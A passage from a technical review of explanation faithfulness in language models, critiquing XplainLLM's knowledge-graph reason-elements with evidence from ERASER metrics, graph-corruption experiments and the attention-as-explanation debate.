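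The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Explanations that give every word a score rely on it, as do tests that erase the high-scoring words to see whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse it, and there is good reason to doubt it for language, since the words in a phrase like "not bad" do not contribute independently.

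They also noticed that papers kept using the assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation is simpler than the model and what it leaves out will matter for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others.

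Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is sensible, but the hard part is developing a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left to others. How faithful is enough also depends on the use. An explanation method that is right about the model nine times out of ten may be good enough for a developer looking for common faults, but unacceptable to a defendant who receives one of the wrong explanations.

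### If nobody can observe the true reason

A more basic objection is that nobody can check an explanation against the model's true reason, because nobody can observe that reason. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and that different proxies may capture different things. *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact about written reasoning, namely whether the computation it describes caused the answer, and likewise accepts that nobody can observe this fact directly. (The detectors in *SIFT* do give a number between 0 and 1, but it is the likelihood that the reasoning is faithful, not a degree of faithfulness.)

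The objection is easy to overstate. If a model's parameters are public, anyone can record every number it computes while producing an answer, but there is no agreed way to translate those billions of numbers into a reason like "because it is Tuesday". A test can also refute an explanation without revealing the true reason. For example, if the answer to the milk question stays the same however one varies the temperature, then it does not depend on temperature.

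Researchers can also create cases in which they know the reason for a model's answer. They can plant a cue that decides the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it, or design a task that a model can solve only through certain intermediate steps. They can then check whether a test of faithfulness gives the right result. Sun reasonably cautions that success on such tasks may not carry over to other tasks and models, but researchers can still rule out a test that fails on these known cases.

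Another approach is to build the model so that the basis for its answer is visible. In a select-predict model, one part selects words from the input and a second part predicts the answer from those words alone. Many researchers call the selected words faithful by construction, because the second part receives no other input.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how this can fail. The first part might work out the answer itself and encode it in the position of the words it selects, for example at the start of the text for "positive" and at the end for "negative". The second part could then get the answer from the positions without using the words' meaning. In the paper's test on film reviews, a separate network that saw only the positions guessed one model's verdict 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This does not prove that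 the second part used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

They also describe an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. The first part of the model might base its verdict on the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which should lead the second part to the same verdict. A reader would see "disappointed" as a sensible reason and would not learn that the verdict came from "Iran".

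Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the usual requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete". When one part of a model selects words and a second part makes the decision, highlighting the selected words accurately shows what the second part receives. However, readers also take the highlight to mean that the model based its decision on the meaning of those words. One therefore has to settle what an explanation claims before testing it.

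### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known measurements come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. DeYoung and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the full input, $r$ is the set of elements the explanation cites, and $j$ is the answer the model gave. The probability the model assigns to that answer given the full input is $m(x)_j$. The backslash means "without", so $m(x \setminus r)_j$ is the probability of the same answer without the cited elements, and $m(r)_j$ is its probability given only those elements.

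Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the cited elements are removed. A high value suggests that the answer depended on them, and a negative value means that removing them raised the probability. Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only the cited elements are kept. A low sufficiency value is better, despite the name, because it means that the cited elements were nearly enough by themselves.

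Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 with its full input, 0.75 without the elements the explanation cites, and 0.30 with those elements alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, so removing the elements made little difference. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the elements alone were far from enough to produce the original probability. With five options, an even guess would be 0.20, and 0.30 is not much higher. An explanation that presents these elements as the basis of the answer fails both tests, though neither test identifies the real basis.

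The cited elements may still have influenced the answer. In the question about the person who sits quietly with moving eyes, for example, the model might rely on "eyes" together with either "quiet" or "silent". If the explanation cites only "quiet", removing it changes little because "silent" remains, and keeping only "quiet" doesn't help because "eyes" is missing. The results could be exactly 0.75 and 0.30. Removing both "quiet" and "silent" would reveal the dependence, but a test that removes only what the explanation cites will miss it.

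The two measures can also rank explanations differently. Suppose that in the same imaginary model the probability is 0.35 without "eyes" and 0.25 with "eyes" alone. Citing "eyes" then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.55, compared with 0.05 and 0.50 for "quiet". "Eyes" scores much better on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency, where lower is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible, and argue that neither measure is wrong. A list of cited elements can mean that the answer depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and each measure tests one of these claims.

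Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Which list is faithful depends on whether the notice is meant to divide up responsibility or to tell the applicant what to fix. Shanklin and colleagues want the purpose of the explanation to settle such choices. But unless developers commit to a claim before they run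 the test, they can pick whichever measure makes their method look best.

DeYoung and colleagues applied their measures to CommonsenseQA questions, using a classifier built on BERT. They used four methods to rank the words in each question, removed or kept the top-ranked words in steps from 1% to 50%, and averaged the results. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the words people had highlighted.

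| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.080 | 0.217 | 0.606 |
| Gradient (the effect of a tiny change to a word's numbers) | 0.124 | 0.226 | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.143 | 0.544 |
| Random order | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.594 |

Attention's comprehensiveness of 0.080 is only slightly better than that of a random order (last row), so it is little evidence for attention. LIME agrees least with people but scores best on the other two measures, so agreement with people is a poor guide to what influenced this classifier. The tests favor LIME, though, because it calculates its scores much as they do, by altering the input and observing the output. The classifier was also weak, with 48.7% of its answers correct.

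Researchers testing a system like XplainLLM must also decide whether to keep the question's text, because the input includes both the text and a graph. If they keep only the top five concepts in the graph but leave the text in place, the language model may reach the answer from the text alone, and any five concepts would then look sufficient. They would have to compare the result with the one from an empty graph.

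### Inputs unlike the training data

Both measures test the model on inputs with parts removed. A question with half its words missing is unlike ordinary training data, so the model may respond to it erratically. If the probability of the answer falls, the missing words may have been the basis for the answer, or the model may only be reacting to an unusual input. The same problem occurs with graphs. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes a toxic molecule for which the fragment picked out by an explanation can look more like a non-toxic molecule to the network, which then changes its prediction.

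Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this common form of the objection is too weak. For a particular trained model, they say, the probability undoubtedly fell because someone removed the words and that model responds to their removal in this way. A model trained on text with missing words might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

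Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it may not. For example, a model could be trained to label single words as positive or negative, then tested by replacing the word with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so its response depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from, and much of the importance score would reflect those accidents.

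As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a damaged copy of every training text that keeps its label and 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points.

Training models on damaged texts also changed the faithfulness scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words for each text and kept the best. These selections had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinarily trained models and 0.32 for models trained on damaged texts. High scores are easier to get from the ordinary models because odd inputs can push their confidence to an extreme. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that people can exploit this weakness to raise an explanation's score.

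The remedy involves retraining, which produces a new model, and a faithful explanation of the new model is not necessarily faithful to the old one. This limitation matters for XplainLLM and for any model already in use.

The objection also applies more strongly to the sufficiency score in the worked example than to the comprehensiveness score. The sufficiency of 0.50 comes from an input with nearly everything missing, and the strangeness of that input could account for much of the fall. The comprehensiveness of 0.05 is harder to dismiss, because the model's answer stayed at 0.75 despite the missing input.

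## Reason-elements unrelated to the answer

Chen and colleagues print one XplainLLM entry in full as an example. In its question, John cares for Lucy but has trouble expressing it, and Lucy, disturbed by his inability to show affection, feels that he is what? The options are "being mean", "negligence", "disinterest", "misunderstood" and "unfeeling". The explained model chose "unfeeling", the correct answer. The five top-ranked reason-elements are "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis", "sneerer" and "helpable". (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.)

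In the why-choose text, the explanation writer says the five words "seem unrelated at first" but suggests they could relate to emotional distance and misunderstanding. According to the writer, "enraged" hints at strong emotion, which may have led the model to associate weakly expressed emotion with "unfeeling"; "sneerer" indicates derision, which the model might have linked to John's apparent lack of feeling; and "helpable" suggests a situation that needs improving. The writer does not explain "delay" or "abiogenesis".

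The main reason given in the text is not from the list. The writer says the model chose "unfeeling" mainly because of how it processed the emotional words in the question and understood the terms. The writer had no measurement of either, and the same sentence would fit almost any answer to a question about feelings.

The elements don't favour "unfeeling" over the other options either. Lucy could just as well see an enraged, sneering man as "being mean". In the why-not-choose text, the writer dismisses that option because the elements do not directly suggest malice. The writer also connects "sneerer" with misunderstanding, right after connecting it with a lack of feeling. The entry still passed human review, and a judge model gave it 4 out of 5 for faithfulness.

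The sister system, LMExplainer, produced an even stranger list when it wrongly chose "clean room" as the answer to a question. Its top elements were "Place Baseball", "Asleep", "Subway", "Ups" and "Mentors". Chen and colleagues show that this time the explanation writer linked all five to the answer. It would be useful to know that a wrong answer had a strange basis, but a developer who wanted to correct the mistake would first have to work out how an element such as "Subway" contributed to it.

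Other lists mix related and unrelated concepts. The one for "reading" includes "war" alongside the sensible "mind focuses", and a list for "spillage" includes "cold day" and "written document". These examples are too few to show how common the problem is, but they raise the question of where the unrelated concepts come from.

### Where irrelevant concepts can enter

Unrelated reason-elements can enter when the system matches words in the question to concepts in ConceptNet. Because one ConceptNet node usually covers every sense of a word, "felt" in Lucy's question could bring in facts about fabric, and "express" could bring in facts about trains. "Ups" might be the plural of "up" or the delivery company, and the list doesn't show which. Matching can also miss a concept. The dataset misspells the first verb of Lucy's question as "carred", so a program that compares spellings may not find "care",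 one of the most useful concepts in the question.

In QA-GNN, the design that XplainLLM follows, Yasunaga and colleagues then widen the search to include every concept on a path of up to two links between two mentioned concepts. A concept needs only one link to each of the two, and the link can be of any kind. Generic concepts such as "human" and "place" qualify easily because they are linked to so many others. The QA-GNN code also merges ConceptNet's 42 relation types into 17, so the network cannot distinguish some types that ConceptNet keeps separate.

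Relevance scoring should remove off-topic concepts, but the limit of 200 concepts can leave many of them in. The scores also may not measure relevance well, since Chen and colleagues do not describe any training on concepts that people had labeled as relevant or irrelevant.

None of this explains why "abiogenesis" came third. The sixth and seventh elements, "begrudge" and "mollify" (to soothe someone), at least concern feelings, so the graph contained better candidates than "abiogenesis" but the ranking put them lower. The limitations section of the XplainLLM paper mentions only faults in the knowledge graph, which would not explain this order.

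One possible cause is that the attention weights of a concept's neighbours must add up to one. Suppose a concept has a single neighbour with a raw score of −5. That neighbour's weight is exp(−5) ÷ exp(−5) = 1, whatever the neighbour means. If another concept has ten neighbours that all score 3, each gets a weight of only 0.1. The single neighbour gets ten times the weight of each of these, despite its lower raw score. Weights from different neighbourhoods are therefore not comparable, and a ranking that compares them may place a concept higher because it is in a sparse part of the graph.

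The single-neighbour case may be rare, because a concept added to the graph to connect two others has at least two neighbours unless pruning removed one. In the formula of Yasunaga and colleagues, the total also includes the concept itself. If the concept also scored −5, its only neighbour would get 0.5 instead of 1. Their weights also add up to one over the messages a concept sends, rather than over the messages it receives as in the formula of Chen and colleagues, so a concept with few links sends each message at a relatively high weight.

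Whether this affects the reason-elements depends on how Chen and colleagues turn link weights into concept ranks, which they do not state. Different rules could reverse the order. Suppose "affection" receives ten weights of 0.1 and "abiogenesis" receives one of 0.9. Adding up the weights puts "affection" first (1.0 against 0.9), but taking the largest weight puts "abiogenesis" first (0.9 against 0.1).

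A known limitation of standard graph attention could also contribute to unrelated reason-elements. In *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) showed that the standard version ranks neighbours in the same order regardless of which node is attending to them. If "abiogenesis" outranks "mollify" for one concept, it does so for every concept that has both as neighbours. A single odd concept could therefore rank first across much of a graph. QA-GNN's scoring does not have this limitation, because it multiplies a list of numbers from one node by a list from the other, so the order can change with the attending node. Chen and colleagues do not specify their scoring function closely enough to tell whether XplainLLM has the limitation.

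Even a correct ranking could produce misleading names. After several rounds of mixing, the numbers stored at "abiogenesis" include information from neighboring concepts and their neighbors. The last layer may give the node a large weight because of information about affection from those neighbors, but the explanation writer receives only the word "abiogenesis".

### A prompt that finds support in any list

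Chen and colleagues prompt the writer to explain why each reason-element supports the answer, with no option to say that an element is unrelated to the answer or counts against it. A writer that follows this prompt will claim that any listed elements support the answer, so the claim cannot be evidence that those elements mattered.

For example, if a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an element influenced the answer, and the writer asserts support for 95% of the elements that did and 90% of those that did not, then reading that the element supports the answer should raise the reader's estimate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. These percentages are invented, but the two rates of asserted support should be close for any writer that follows the prompt, because the writer is not given any information about whether the model used the element.

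The same elements can also support a different answer. If the model being explained had chosen "being mean", the writer could have cited "enraged" for John's anger, "sneerer" for his contempt, and "delay" for the time he kept Lucy waiting. That explanation would probably be more convincing than the published one.

The writer noted that the list looked unrelated and left out two of the five elements, so a defender could argue that it didn't simply follow instructions, though it left out none for "clean room". Leaving out "abiogenesis" may show that the word is hard to connect in meaning with "unfeeling". It isn't evidence that the explained model ignored "abiogenesis", because the writer is a language model with no access to the explained model's computation. The prompt also requires a short answer, which is another reason to skip the hardest words.

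A better prompt would let the writer sort the elements into those that support the answer, those that oppose it and those with no evident connection. For "unfeeling", the writer could then report that two or three of the top five elements made no sense. This would describe the list more honestly, but readers still wouldn't know whether the list accurately describes the model.

### Did the model use the odd element?

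"Abiogenesis" could be in the list for two reasons. The explained model may have relied on it, since neural networks pick up accidental patterns in their training data. The odd element would then be the most valuable part of the explanation, like "Tuesday" in the invented milk question. Or the model may have answered on some other basis, and the system that extracts reason-elements misreported that basis.

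The second reading seems more likely for an ordinary question. RoBERTa-large alone answers most of the questions correctly, so most answers do not require a graph, let alone an unrelated concept in it. But this general pattern does not establish what happened with Lucy's question, and a combined model may rely on a graph even when it could answer without one.

Unrelated elements would provide a useful control. For each question, researchers could prepare three lists of five elements: the real one, one from a different question and one drawn at random from ConceptNet. The explanation writer would receive each list with the same question, answer and prompt. People who hadn't seen the lists would then read the explanations in pairs and pick the one based on the real elements. If they were right only half the time, the explanations would look equally good whichever list was used. If they did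 much better, the real elements would be more relevant than the unrelated ones, but the model might still not have used them to reach its answer.

To separate the two readings, researchers would have to make a similar substitution inside the explained model. They would replace the five top-ranked concepts in its graph with random ones, then do the same with five low-ranked concepts, and compare the effects on the answer. A clearly larger effect from replacing the top-ranked concepts would favour the reading that the model relied on them. If the effects were about the same, the ranking would not reflect which concepts mattered to the answer.

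Chen and colleagues report neither control for XplainLLM. Anyone could run the control on the explanation writer, because the dataset includes the questions, answers and elements, and the paper gives the prompt. Each entry lists 50 elements, so an easier check would be to have a program count how often a word such as "abiogenesis" ranks high for unrelated questions. If the same odd words kept coming up, that would suggest the ranking reflects fixed features of the graph or the network more than it reflects the question.

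### Filters for irrelevant concepts

Research on question answering with knowledge graphs has produced better ways to remove irrelevant concepts. These are usually meant to make answers more accurate and inputs shorter, but they could also make lists of reason-elements look more sensible.

A minimum score is the simplest remedy for a fixed quota like XplainLLM's 200 concepts. *SGR* (2026) compares each triple with the question and keeps those whose similarity in meaning passes a threshold, so it can discard almost all of an unhelpful graph. It can also use a quota. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) reduces computation by comparing links with the question before a language model scores them. When a concept has too many links, the system keeps the ones most similar to the question for closer scoring by the model and gives the others a minimal weight.

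*Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) argues that the simple similarity filtering in QA-GNN and other earlier methods often lets noise through because it compares triples only with the question as a whole. Its own method also compares them with simpler questions derived from the original, and hides parts of each triple before comparing. For the milk question, the triple (fridge, UsedFor, keeping food cold) might match better with "fridge" hidden, since the question asks for a place without naming it. *UniRel* (2025) instead uses the structure of the graph, and removes overly generic entities linked to very many others. This would remove "human" and "place" but probably not "abiogenesis".

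Another option is to ask a language model which links are relevant. *ReMindRAG* (2025) prompts the model to count a link as relevant if it can directly support or refute the conclusion or provides key evidence, and to count redundant or off-topic information as irrelevant. Unlike XplainLLM's writing prompt, this prompt lets the model reject what it is given.

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Align-GRAG*, train a graph network to do the filtering. For each training question, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, receives the question, the correct answer and a retrieved subgraph, and writes a short chain of reasoning from the question to the answer. For a question about the name of the first Harry Potter novel, the chain is that J.K. Rowling wrote it and that it is *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. This identifies "J.K. Rowling" as a useful node, unlike "fantasy" or "Harry Potter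 fanbase". The graph network then learns to give high scores to the nodes that resemble the chain, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NA}} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i=1}^{|V|} p_{\text{reasoning}}(i) \log \frac{p_{\text{reasoning}}(i)}{p_{\text{predict}}(i)}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of nodes. The system measures how similar each node's text is to the chain and converts the similarities into shares that add up to one. $p_{\text{reasoning}}(i)$ is node $i$'s share, and $p_{\text{predict}}(i)$ is the network's estimate of that share from the graph and the question. The loss is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. After training, the network no longer needs the chain. It selects the highest-scoring nodes and their immediate neighbours, and passes this smaller graph to the language model that answers the question.

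The method improves accuracy. On WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a knowledge graph, Xu and colleagues report 57.0%, against 55.0% for the next-best method. They put the gain at 4.76%, but that is the lead over the third-best method. The method's first answer was right for 76.3% of the questions, and for 73.7% without the node scoring and pruning. Replacing the similarities to the chain with random labels lowered the figure to 68.6%, so the content of the labels mattered for accuracy. XplainLLM lacks a control of this kind, and this experiment is a good model for one.

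In a separate test without further training of the answering model, pruning cut the average input from 2,577 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 699, and the model's first answer was still correct about 45% of the time. Pruning to 497 tokens lowered that to 43%, so a filter can also remove concepts that help the model answer correctly.

### Why a more relevant list need not be more faithful

The filter in *Align-GRAG* learns from reasoning chains that Llama-3.1-70B writes after seeing the correct answer. A different model, usually Llama-2-7B, answers the questions. The filter therefore keeps nodes that, judging by Llama-3.1-70B's chains, help connect a question to its correct answer. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the chains without seeing the correct answer, the share of correct first answers fell from 76.3% to 74.4%. Seeing the correct answer helps it choose relevant concepts, but doesn't help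 explain why the answering model chose a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues report a "faithfulness" of 87% for their chains, but in a different sense. GPT-4o judged 100 chains, labelling each as faithful if it helped to answer the question without inventing details or contradicting the context. This tests whether the chains are relevant and grounded, and does not measure the answering model.

Filtering also makes a sensible-looking list weaker evidence that the ranking works. Suppose 20 of a graph's 100 concepts are relevant. Five concepts picked at random would all be relevant only about once in 5,000 tries, so a ranking with five relevant concepts at the top would be evidence that the method works. If a filter first removes 78 of the 80 irrelevant concepts, five random picks are all relevant 59% of the time. The list could then look sensible mostly because of the filter, even if the attention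 weights were meaningless.

If a concept is filtered out of the graph before the model answers, its node cannot influence the answer, and an explanation that cites only the remaining nodes will not wrongly attribute the answer to it. The model may still use the same idea from the text of the question, or ignore the remaining nodes altogether. *Breaking the Static Graph* lacks even this limited assurance, because it keeps rejected links in the graph with a small weight.

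Filtering the list after the answer is worse. If the explained model did rely on "abiogenesis", removing the word would make the explanation for Lucy's question look better and hide the fault a developer most needs to find.

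## Whether attention over a knowledge graph shows what the model used

Treating XplainLLM's reason-elements as the model's reasons relies on a three-step argument. First, a language model answers more questions correctly with a knowledge graph attached, so it uses the graph. Second, attention shows how much weight the graph network gives each part of the graph, so it marks the parts the model used. Third, the concepts with the most attention are therefore the reasons for the answer. Researchers have tested each step, mostly on the older systems that XplainLLM's design is based on.

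### Accuracy with and without the graph

*KagNet* (2019) introduced a system that uses attention to weight the paths between concepts in the question and concepts in an answer option. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2020) introduced MHGRN, which passes messages across several links at once. Its developers claim that it is easier to interpret than earlier methods. Yasunaga and colleagues compared both systems with QA-GNN on a part of CommonsenseQA set aside for testing, and Chen and colleagues tested LMExplainer on the same part.

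| Language model | Graph module | Accuracy without graph | Accuracy with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | KagNet | 68.69% | 69.01% |
| RoBERTa-large | MHGRN | 68.69% | 71.11% |
| RoBERTa-large | QA-GNN | 68.69% | 73.41% |
| RoBERTa-large | LMExplainer | 70.19% | 77.31% |
| Llama-2-7B | LMExplainer | 78.24% | 77.36% |

RoBERTa-large became more accurate in all four cases, though two other graph modules that Yasunaga and colleagues list lowered its accuracy slightly. LMExplainer's gain of 7 percentage points may not all come from the graph. Its graph network follows the design of QA-GNN, which reached only 72.36% when Chen and colleagues ran it.

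Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with the graph, but it gained 1.4 points on the development questions and 1.0 on the OpenBookQA test, so the graph seems to have made little difference. Chen and colleagues present the combination as nearly as accurate as Llama-2-7B alone, while also providing explanations. But if the graph doesn't improve accuracy, then accuracy can't be evidence that the combination uses the graph.

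Equal accuracy with and without the graph also doesn't prove that the graph is unused, because it might correct some answers and spoil as many others. *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used the correct answers to decide, option by option, whether to trust RoBERTa-large alone or RoBERTa-large with MHGRN. This raised accuracy to 81.4%, from 70.6% without the graph and 73.3% with it. Much of that gain could be due to chance. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that two runs of one system were both right on only 69% of questions, although the system averages about 74%. Picking the better run for each question would therefore give about 80%, even though the runs don't differ in whether they use a graph.

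These language models are all old. BERT dates from 2018, RoBERTa-large from 2019 and Llama-2-7B from 2023. RoBERTa-large alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, which left the graph more room to help than a stronger model would. The results below show what can go wrong with a graph module, but not how one behaves when attached to a current model. Finding that out would require rerunning the tests, even for the Llama-3-8B combination in XplainLLM.

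### Corrupting the graph

If a model uses the facts in a graph, false facts should lower its accuracy. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this on MHGRN and on a simpler system called RN, both built on a small version of BERT. They trained each system with the original ConceptNet, froze it, and then corrupted the whole graph before testing. They had five ways of doing this:

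- swapping the relations of randomly chosen pairs of links
- replacing each link's relation with the one that made the triple least believable
- moving one end of each link to a concept that was not a neighbour
- deleting all but ten links
- letting a program learn which relations to substitute

The last method used reinforcement learning to train a program to produce a graph that made as little sense as possible while the system using it still answered correctly. At each step, the program took a concept, chose one of its links, and replaced the link's relation with one of the least believable alternatives. The reward was higher when the frozen system's answer probabilities stayed close to the correct answers.

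To measure how far a corrupted graph had drifted from the original in meaning, Raman and colleagues used an aggregated triple score:

$$\text{ATS} = \frac{1}{|T'|} \sum_{(e_1, r, e_2) \in T'} s(e_1, r, e_2)$$

$T'$ is the set of triples in the corrupted graph and $|T'|$ is their number. The function $s$ is a separate model, trained on the original graph, that estimates how likely a triple is to belong in that graph, from 0 to 1. The score is the average of $s$ over all the triples in $T'$. Deleting triples barely changes the score, because the ten surviving triples are still true. Raman and colleagues therefore also compared the structure of the graphs, which all five methods changed drastically.

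The results for MHGRN were as follows. The last two rows are comparisons in which the system gets no information from a graph.

| Graph at test time | Triple score (CommonsenseQA) | CommonsenseQA accuracy | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.940 | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 0.831 | 53.42% | 67.30% |
| Relations replaced | 0.329 | 52.22% | 67.60% |
| Links moved | 0.505 | 52.22% | 67.00% |
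| Links deleted | 0.933 | 51.00% | 67.60% |
| Learned corruption | 0.314 | 55.52% | 67.70% |
| Graph network's output set to zero | – | 53.99% | 66.40% |
| Separate model trained without a graph | – | 53.41% | 62.00% |

On CommonsenseQA, the four simple corruptions removed the whole gain, so MHGRN depended on the graph there. Swapping relations changes only the labels on the links and leaves every concept and connection in place, so the labels, which a list of reason-elements leaves out, must have mattered.

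The learned corruption kept 2.1 points of the 3.8-point gain, even though its graph had the lowest triple score. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence that such systems don't use a graph as a person would. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the original graph, because the program's reward depended on the correct answers, so it could search for false labels that happened to push MHGRN towards them. The result shows that a senseless graph can help MHGRN, but MHGRN might still make sensible use of the original graph.

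The OpenBookQA results give a stronger reason for doubt, because no corruption lowered MHGRN's score by more than one point. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%, against 62.0% for the model trained without a graph. Nearly three quarters of the apparent gain therefore remained without any graph information. Training with a graph attached may have improved the rest of the system, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Either way, most of the gain is not evidence that MHGRN used facts from the graph to answer these questions.

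Raman and colleagues found the same insensitivity in two systems that recommend films and music. On film ratings, swapping all the relations in the graph did not change either system's measured performance.

They also took 30 questions from each benchmark that MHGRN had answered correctly and, for every option, retrieved the path with the most attention. Three people rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and option. Paths from the original ConceptNet averaged about 0.36 for making sense on both benchmarks. For relevance, they averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. Paths from the learned corruption scored about the same on CommonsenseQA (0.35 for making sense and 0.12 for relevance), but made less sense on OpenBookQA (0.20).

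These ratings are weak evidence. The raters barely agreed: their agreement score was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the paths were also for wrong answer options, which may have no relevant path. Finally, a low rating means only that a path was a poor explanation for a reader, and MHGRN may still have relied on it.

One rated example is more useful than the averages. In the question, James decides not to print his cards because he wants to be more personal, and the answer is "handwritten". The raters accepted the original path, in which "print" is the antonym of "handwritten", and rejected the corrupted path, in which "print" does not desire "handwritten". An explanation that only listed concepts would give "print" and "handwritten" in both cases.

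### Counting links instead of reading concepts

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN are needed. They retrained each system with a pruning method that pushes the numbers in a network towards zero unless accuracy depends on them, and none of the three systems lost accuracy.

In all three systems, pruning removed almost all of the layer that reads each concept's initial embedding, the numbers that distinguish a node for "waterfall" from one for "bridge". In QA-GNN, the layer for the relevance scores could also be pruned. The part that encodes each link, using its relation and the types of the two concepts, was much harder to prune.

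Wang and colleagues then built a system that does little more than count how often each kind of link occurs in an option's graph. A kind is defined by a relation and the types of concept at its two ends. A small network turns the counts into a score and adds it to the language model's score for the text. For the question about moving eyes, the counts for "reading" would include a UsedFor link from a question concept to an option concept, but would not show that the concepts are "eyes" and "reading".

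With RoBERTa-large, the counter reached 74.13% on the CommonsenseQA test questions, compared with QA-GNN's 73.41%. A refined version, Graph Soft Counter, reached 74.48%. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of link and adds these up across the graph. Its graph module has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's. On OpenBookQA, Graph Soft Counter beat QA-GNN by 2.5 points.

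Graph Soft Counter worked best with only the concepts that appear in the question and the option. Adding up to 256 other concepts from ConceptNet lowered its accuracy slightly. Concepts from outside the question, such as "glasses for people with poor eyesight" and "abiogenesis", make a list of reason-elements look like an explanation, but an equally accurate system can work without them.

If XplainLLM's graph network also works mainly by counting, the names of its reason-elements misdescribe how it works. Two concepts of the same type with the same pattern of links would be interchangeable to the network, even if one were "mollify" and the other "abiogenesis". A faithful explanation would be something like "the graph for this option has more links of the kinds that usually go with correct answers". Meaning would still matter indirectly, because ConceptNet links concepts that are related in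 meaning, such as "eyes" and "reading".

The design of CommonsenseQA may help the counter. The one option that a worker made up may have fewer links to the question than the four from ConceptNet, so counting links would help eliminate it. This can't fully explain the counter's results, because the questions in OpenBookQA don't come from ConceptNet.

The original system may still have used the concept numbers, however. Two systems can be equally accurate and work differently, like the two sorting programs in Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Pruning also involves retraining, so it shows only that a system can learn to do without concept numbers. A result from Raman and colleagues supports this objection. When they replaced the numbers for concepts and relations in a trained MHGRN with random ones, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 57.2% to 54.0%. The trained system was using at least one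 of these two sets of numbers, though the experiment doesn't show which.

Wang and colleagues compared the systems' individual answers. Graph Soft Counter's correct answers overlapped most with those from another run of the same system, then with those of QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa-large alone, in that order. They conclude that Graph Soft Counter's reasoning ability covers that of the other graph systems. But the systems' accuracy follows the same order, and a more accurate system will usually share more correct answers with any other. All four also use RoBERTa-large to read the text, which would make their answers similar whatever their graph modules did.

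A direct test would randomly swap the numbers that represent concepts among nodes of the same type in a trained system, without retraining it or changing the links. If the answers stayed the same, the concept names would be irrelevant to that system. If many answers changed, counting alone could not explain the system's answers.

Even a system as transparent as Graph Soft Counter is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues recommend explaining its answers by looking at the number it learns for each link, where a larger number means a more important link. The largest, 0.96, belongs to a Desires link between two concepts in the question. Such a link normally appears in every option's graph, so it adds the same amount to every option's score. The links that decide the answer must therefore have smaller numbers.

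### The dispute over attention

Researchers already disagreed about whether attention explains the output of text classifiers. These are simpler than a graph network because a single attention layer weights the words of a text and the model bases its output on the weighted sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is left out, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. Attention correlated only weakly with either. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. Such weights were often easy to find. They argued that if a model would give the same output while attending to entirely different words,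 its original attention weights cannot faithfully explain that output.

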